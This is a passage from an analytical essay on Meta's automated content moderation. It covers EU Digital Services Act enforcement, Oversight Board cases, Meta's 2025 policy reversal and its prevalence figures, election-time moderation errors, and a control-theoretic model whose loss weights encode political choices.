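The woman whose affectionate slur Facebook removed can use a statement of reasons to argue that her comment was friendly, but she would need error rates for reclaimed slurs to know whether the software makes the same mistake with thousands of other people. Neither the statement nor the error rates would show why Meta made the policy decision to risk removing friendly comments rather than leave more attacks up.

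The DSA does most to make individual moderation decisions transparent. It also requires reports on the accuracy of moderation systems, but a company can meet that requirement without telling readers much. A widely repeated figure shows how ambiguous such numbers can be. According to leaked Meta documents cited by EFF, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". That presumably means that 77% of certain deletions were mistakes, not that the software deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. Either would be alarming, but they describe very different systems.

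Independent researchers could supply some of the missing information. Paola Bellissens of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that access to platforms' data lets researchers study effects on people's health, among other things. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Public data wouldn't include posts that a filter had blocked, so checking those would require access to the company's own records.

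Full disclosure could help spammers evade removal by revealing the exact threshold, and could expose private or harmful material in removed posts. A company can avoid much of this harm by showing sensitive details to auditors in confidence and publishing their findings. It has less excuse for keeping its rules secret, because people need to know the rules to follow them.

### Two clicks and a text box

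In the same October 2025 findings, the Commission accused Meta of making it too hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Reporting took between 11 and 20 clicks, and people who appealed couldn't explain why or attach evidence. The Commission had opened the case in April 2024.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made changes Meta had offered legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks and choose a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta will remove emotionally manipulative language, including prompts to consult a lawyer first. People who appeal will get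 a text box and can attach up to three files.

Meta thereby avoided a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, Kitson (2026) puts this maximum at more than €12 billion.

The text box is an improvement for people like the woman in the example. She could now explain that the comment was a joke between friends, or attach a message from her friend confirming it, and Meta wouldn't need to study her profile.

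But the commitments cover only how complaints are submitted, not how they are handled. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the group has documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year, over 360 of them in EU countries, and that account holders described their efforts to get redress under the DSA as largely unsuccessful. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Platforms currently have to respond to complaints in a timely manner, which can still mean weeks without an account someone needs for work.

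The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. It can open new proceedings, though none on Meta's moderation and complaints are currently open.

Easier reporting is meant to protect users, but it may also unintentionally lead to more automated decisions. If many people gave up partway through the old form, a two-click process could produce far more reports, and Meta is reducing the number of reviewers who might read them. Unless it hires more, software will probably handle most of the increase. That could still be better than leaving illegal content unreported.

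### Scam advertisements

Three days later, on 3 December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of doing too little to detect scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-generated images or video of public figures who appeared to have made money from an investment. The Commission alleged that Meta had failed to detect fake accounts that posted such advertisements in large numbers, often automatically, and had not given users adequate tools for reporting them.

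The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, exchange warnings with banks and take effective measures to find scams proactively. It also wants Meta to give human reviewers adequate training and resources to recognise scams. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

Requiring both software and reviewers makes sense for scams. Detection has to be largely automatic to keep up with scammers, but a model trained on last month's scams may miss a new kind. A reviewer who recognises it can provide the examples needed to find others like it. The Commission's suggestions would let Meta go ahead with its plan to give AI more of this work, but would make it harder to cut reviewers first and check the results later.

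Article 8's ban on general monitoring duties is a weaker objection to proactive detection for advertisements than for ordinary posts. Meta sells the space, chooses who sees each advertisement and earns money from it, so asking it to check its customers is closer to regulating a business transaction than to monitoring conversation. If the Commission demanded the same checks on private users' comments, the demand would be much harder to reconcile with Article 8.

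### The Oversight Board on automation

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds through a trust, reviews a small number of Meta's content decisions and makes recommendations. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its broader recommendations.

One of the Oversight Board's first cases concerned a Brazilian woman's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. Software removed it in October 2020 because some of the photos showed nipples, although Instagram's rules allowed nudity for this purpose and the words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese on the image. Once the board took up the case, Meta restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended that Meta get better at reading text in images, tell people when software has removed their post, and audit a sample of automated removals.

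A later case shows how matching can repeat a mistake. Meta had added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia to a list of banned images, and its software removed copies wherever people posted them. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but each successful appeal reversed only one removal. The cartoon stayed on the list, and the software kept removing copies, until the case reached the board in 2022. The board told Meta to reconsider listed items when many appeals against them succeed, and to publish error rates for its lists. The first measure is a practical answer to Douek's complaint that appeals leave the system unchanged, because it uses appeals to find mistakes in the lists.

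The Oversight Board will review Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). By the end of 2025 Meta had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations, but a response can be a refusal, so that number doesn't show how many it adopted. Meta calls the board an industry-leading model, but the board can't make Meta publish a threshold or hire a reviewer. The board works best when a single case exposes a fault that Meta is willing to fix.

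### From temporary to permanent

EFF's position has changed as automated moderation has spread. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sent reviewers home, EFF argued that platforms rushing to adopt automated moderation should make it highly transparent, easy to appeal and temporary, warning that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it.

Six years later, York and McSherry (2026) drop the third demand in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. They write that automation is now a permanent part of how platforms govern speech, and that the question is under what conditions companies should use it. They acknowledge that software can spare reviewers from disturbing material, but think it is too early to tell whether it will become more precise.

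EFF is conceding to events here more than changing its principles. It still says automation should help human moderators, not replace them. It wants companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, especially in languages with little training data, and check outside suppliers against the same standards. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, civil society standards under which companies should automate removals only when they have sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process.

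EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly and users to be able to supply context, while the EU's DSA only forbids platforms from leaving the decision to software alone. Meta's text box lets users supply context but does not necessarily ensure that a human decides the appeal promptly.

EFF also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, either openly or in effect. Several laws in force already do. A government that wants fast removal without broad filtering could reserve the shortest deadlines for orders that identify a particular item, as the EU did for terrorist content, and allow more time when a platform has to judge a complaint for itself. It could also penalise patterns of wrongful removals, and not just patterns of missed violations. If only missed violations are penalised, the safest threshold for a company will often be one that removes too much.

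## Does automation hide political choices?

Users can appeal and lawmakers can demand reports, but somebody first has to notice a problem and object to it. Gorwa and colleagues worry that successful automation would make this less likely. They call the danger depoliticisation, which means making a contested political choice look like a technical matter, so that it draws less public argument. Their reasoning has four steps:

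1. Rules about what people may say are political choices.
2. Holding a company to account for these choices requires public attention.
3. Automation that works smoothly removes the occasions for paying attention.
4. So automation that works well could make platforms less accountable.

Unlike most criticisms of automated moderation, the argument that it hides political choices becomes stronger as the software improves, and it implies that a perfectly accurate system would be the most worrying kind.

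Gorwa and colleagues use the email spam filter as an analogy. It can be hard to decide whether a message is spam because the answer depends on context, and one person may welcome a charity's appeal that annoys another. Filters now work well enough that few people think about the question, and they ask what would happen if the same became true of hate speech.

People may have stopped arguing about spam filters because they are satisfied with them, but silence about content moderation is weaker evidence of agreement. Email users can open the spam folder and rescue a message. When a platform removes a post, readers have no such folder and may never learn that the post existed.

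### Who counts as a terrorist?

Facebook once boasted of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda. Gorwa and colleagues object that this figure doesn't show who counts as a terrorist. Facebook published such numbers only for ISIS and al-Qaeda, and didn't say whether it also automatically blocked support for more contested organisations, such as Kurdish or Kashmiri separatist groups. Facebook could have added ten groups to its list or dropped ten without changing the percentage much.

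Meta still makes choices like this, and it doesn't always draw attention to them. In two sentences at the end of its March 2026 integrity report, Meta announced that it was changing its definition of "Violence Inducing Entities". It would remove content about QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose left-wing movement, if it also contained signs of a threat. Treating the two alike is a political judgment, and so is deciding what counts as a sign of a threat.

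The first premise therefore holds for terrorism and hate speech, though it matters much less for malicious software or known images of child abuse, because hardly anyone disputes the rules against them.

The second premise needs more qualification. A regulator or court can hold a company to account while most people ignore the subject, and disclosure duties exist partly to make that possible. Public attention can also do harm. A few weeks before Meta changed its rules in January 2025, Brendan Carr, the incoming chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, sent the company a letter accusing it of joining a "censorship cartel" and raising the prospect of a government review of its moderation, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. People troubled by that letter might prefer moderation to attract less attention, but at least a few specialists outside the company still need to monitor it.

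### Meta's reversal in January 2025

The third premise looks wrong as a forecast, because moderation became more openly political as automation spread after 2020. On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced the largest change in Meta's moderation policy in years. He said governments and traditional media had pushed for more and more censorship, and that much of this was "clearly political" (Zuckerberg, 2025, *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*). Fortune (2025) noted that Meta cited "recent elections" as a catalyst.

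Meta rewrote its policy on hate speech and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, compared the old and new texts for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to platforms' terms. Users may now call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. They may also argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and for keeping gay people out of them on religious grounds. Meta also dropped its bans on describing women as household objects and on blaming groups for spreading Covid-19. Slurs, blackface and Holocaust denial remained forbidden.

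At the same time, Meta cut back automated detection, except for illegal and high-severity material, and relied more on user reports. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) explains that the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta gave its error rate as the reason. In December 2024 it had been removing millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals, excluding large spam attacks, may have been mistakes.

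In the United States, Meta also replaced its outside fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write and rate short notes that add context to misleading posts. Meta still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, according to its *Community Notes PAO* (2026). The Oversight Board later advised against extending the notes to every country. Tech Policy Press reports that the Board also warned that the notes' design may not suit them to be a platform's main tool against misinformation, even in the best circumstances.

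FIRE, an American free-speech group, said Meta's changes closely matched its own recommendations. EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes, and hoped the company would apply the lighter restrictions evenly and not only to heated American topics. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* (2025) criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and publishing nothing about any study of their effects on human rights. It also asked Meta to assess whether reducing automated detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries with armed conflicts.

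### What the later figures can show

By Meta's count, mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. The prevalence of most kinds of harm stayed much the same. On Facebook, bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose more, and the later figures for it are harder to interpret.

| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation of the change |
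|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The share roughly tripled in 18 months. Some of the increase was real, but because of the change in labelling, nobody outside Meta can tell how much. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a further rise that spring to the changes made to reduce mistakes, and says the company took steps to limit the rise. Meta had accepted more gore in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. That may have been a good trade-off, but the company never said how much gore it would accept for each mistake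 avoided.

For hateful conduct, the figures are even less informative, because prevalence counts only what the current rules forbid. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views go to posts that break the old rules, and the new rules allow posts that account for 40 of those views. If views of the newly allowed posts then double to 80 and the other 60 stay the same, the company will report that prevalence fell from 0.10% to 0.06%, even though it would have risen to 0.14% under the old rules.

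This resembles the depoliticisation that Gorwa and colleagues describe. A reader who sees a steady or falling line may conclude that little has changed, although Meta has changed what the line measures. Meta could prevent this misreading by labelling one sample under both the old and the new rules for a year.

### Does the reversal refute the argument?

Automation does not inevitably keep moderation out of public debate. More than 1,000 people and organisations sent the Oversight Board comments on the 11 cases it decided in April 2025, several of them about gender and migration.

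But Gorwa and colleagues asked what would happen if the systems worked so smoothly that people took them for granted. They didn't predict that attention would fade regardless. Meta's systems don't work that smoothly, since the company admits to wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of items a day. The uproar also followed a public announcement by the chief executive, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened if Meta had changed the same thresholds quietly.

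A better test would be a large automated system that rarely makes headlines, and Meta's blocking of gambling content in Indonesia may be one. To comply with Indonesian law, Meta restricted about 148 million items there in the first half of 2024 and over 84 million in the second half, which was nearly all the content it restricted worldwide under local laws. Indonesians may well have argued about the law itself, and many people would support it. But Meta describes these blocks in a short passage of its reports that gives no error rate, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 148 million items were really about gambling.

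The reversal also shows how few people can change the rules. According to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks* (2026), Meta didn't consult its Oversight Board beforehand. Zuckerberg said the old restrictions on immigration and gender were out of touch with "mainstream discourse", but 95% of the people who use Meta's services live outside the United States, and mainstream views differ between countries.

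Executives could have given the same orders to human reviewers, so automation didn't create this power, but it does reduce the number of people who know the rules. A company with thousands of reviewers has to write its rules down for them, and in 2017 journalists obtained the guidelines that protected "white men" but not "black children". A threshold or a prompt may be known only to a small team. As Meta cuts its review staff, fewer people will be able to notice a bad rule and tell a reporter. This seems the best reason to keep a weaker version of the third premise, which is that automation can move important choices to where fewer people see them, even though it doesn't stop people from arguing about the rules they can see.

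### Technical errors at election time

In November 2026, some Meta employees also suggested that opaque AI systems can obscure contentious moderation decisions, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*. Meta denied any political bias. The employees described what the systems make possible, which is weak evidence that Meta has hidden a particular decision this way.

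The elections that autumn show why the suspicion is hard to settle. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and of restricting the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The campaign also found that Meta's software had translated comments calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner as calling him a future president. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced more restrictions than Bolsonaro's.

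Meta blamed technical errors and denied treating the candidates unequally. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate, and that the errors differed between candidates, which undermined Meta's claim that the cause was technical.

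That last inference is weaker than it sounds. If five independent errors were each equally likely to affect either candidate, all five would affect the same one about 6% of the time. A single fault that affected many of one candidate's posts could also look like bias. To distinguish error from bias, the court would need a record of every restriction on both campaigns, including the score and software version behind each one. It could also have the software process thousands of comments twice, with the candidates' names swapped the second time. Opaque software therefore hides political choices only as long as its owner is allowed to refuse such tests.

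In the United States, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its day of action on 17 October. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. Under either explanation, the suspension was closer to spam filtering than to judging speech. But even a rule about bursts of activity can have political effects, because protests and campaigns produce them.

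These errors became public within hours because they affected a president and a national movement. In its reply to the Brazilian court, Meta listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Ordinary users who suspect bias have no comparable way to get an answer.

### Giving the priorities numbers

If automation can hide political choices, one remedy is to write them down as numbers. In *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would require this, though they developed it to understand how millions of separate decisions add up. That question is close to Douek's case for judging whole systems.

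Control theory is the mathematics of steering a changing system by repeatedly measuring it and correcting it, as a thermostat does with a room. Here the room is a platform. At each step the software measures the total harmfulness of posts, the number of posts and the engagement they receive. It compares each measurement $s_p$ with a target $r_p$, and looks for the actions that minimise a loss:

$$L = \sum_p w_p\left(\frac{s_p - r_p}{r_p}\right)^2 + w_{\text{prop}}\,P$$

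Each weight $w_p$ sets how much a missed target matters. The term $P$ penalizes disproportionate actions, such as banning someone for a mild insult.

The choice of weights can determine which policy is selected. Suppose a light policy leaves harm 20% above its target and activity and engagement each 10% below theirs, while a strict policy meets the harm target but leaves activity and engagement each 18% below theirs. If every weight is 1 and both policies are proportionate, the light policy is selected because its loss is lower, at 0.060 against 0.065. Raising the weight on harm to 1.5 increases the light policy's loss to 0.080, so the strict policy is selected instead.

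Tessa and colleagues simulated 10,000 users over 100 steps. For every post, a moderator could do nothing, issue a warning, show the post to fewer people, remove it or ban its author. They took the effects of these actions from earlier studies of real platforms. A warning, for example, makes a user's later posts about 10% less harmful on average. The table gives the losses of five of the six moderators tested, with all weights set to 1.

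| Simulated moderator | Harm | Activity | Engagement | Disproportionate actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.462 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.158 | 0.621 |
| Removes every post above a fixed score | 0.000 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.032 | 0.677 |
| Matches each action to the post's severity | 0.000 | 0.154 | 0.161 | 0.000 | 0.315 |
| Controller that predicts future effects | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.042 | Almost 0 | 0.080 |
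| Controller that also tracks past deviations | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.065 |

Both controllers did far better than the rest, and they kept their lead when the researchers simulated a temporary surge of harmful posts. But they were the only moderators designed to minimise the loss used to score them, which explains a large part of their advantage. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes moderation hard. Its users don't influence one another, and its moderators know how harmful each post is, so they never mistake a slur used between friends for an attack.

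By this measure, removing every post above a fixed score was worse than doing nothing. That ranking depends on the weights, and it would reverse if harm counted for about 13% more than each of the other goals. Weighting the goals equally is therefore a choice that affects the result, even though it looks neutral.

Setting the targets also involves choices. Tessa and colleagues set the targets for activity and engagement at the levels of a platform with no moderation, so the formula penalizes every post lost through moderation, including abusive ones. This helps explain why the predictive controller largely stopped using bans once its prediction horizon was long enough, since a banned user posts nothing. The formula has no term for the people that user had harassed, who might welcome the ban.

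### Who sets the weights?

Tessa and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights. They write that what platforms should aim for is "inherently normative and contextual", and that their framework makes such choices explicit. It does so only for people who can see the weights. On a commercial platform, the company would set them, and nothing in the method requires it to publish them or consult anyone. If it kept them secret, a user could learn only that the system had chosen the action with the lowest loss, an explanation that leaves out the political choices behind the weights.

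A controller could also make political decisions harder to trace to anyone. During the simulated surge, the controller that tracks past deviations chose harsher actions for posts of the same severity. The researchers cite contentious elections as one possible cause of such a surge. A real platform run this way might therefore demote a post in a quiet month but remove an equally harmful one just before a vote, even though nobody had decided to tighten the rules for the election.

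If the weights were published, the method would reveal more political choices than it hides. Meta's 2025 tradeoff between graphic violence and wrongful removals would have appeared as a change in a number, and critics could have asked why Meta chose it. Outsiders could run the simulation with their own weights and see who gains. The weights would also be safer to disclose than exact removal thresholds, since knowing how much a company values engagement doesn't tell a spammer how to word a message. But people would also have to debate what the formula measures, because adjusting the weights can't protect anything it leaves out, and this version leaves out both wrongful removals and differences between groups.
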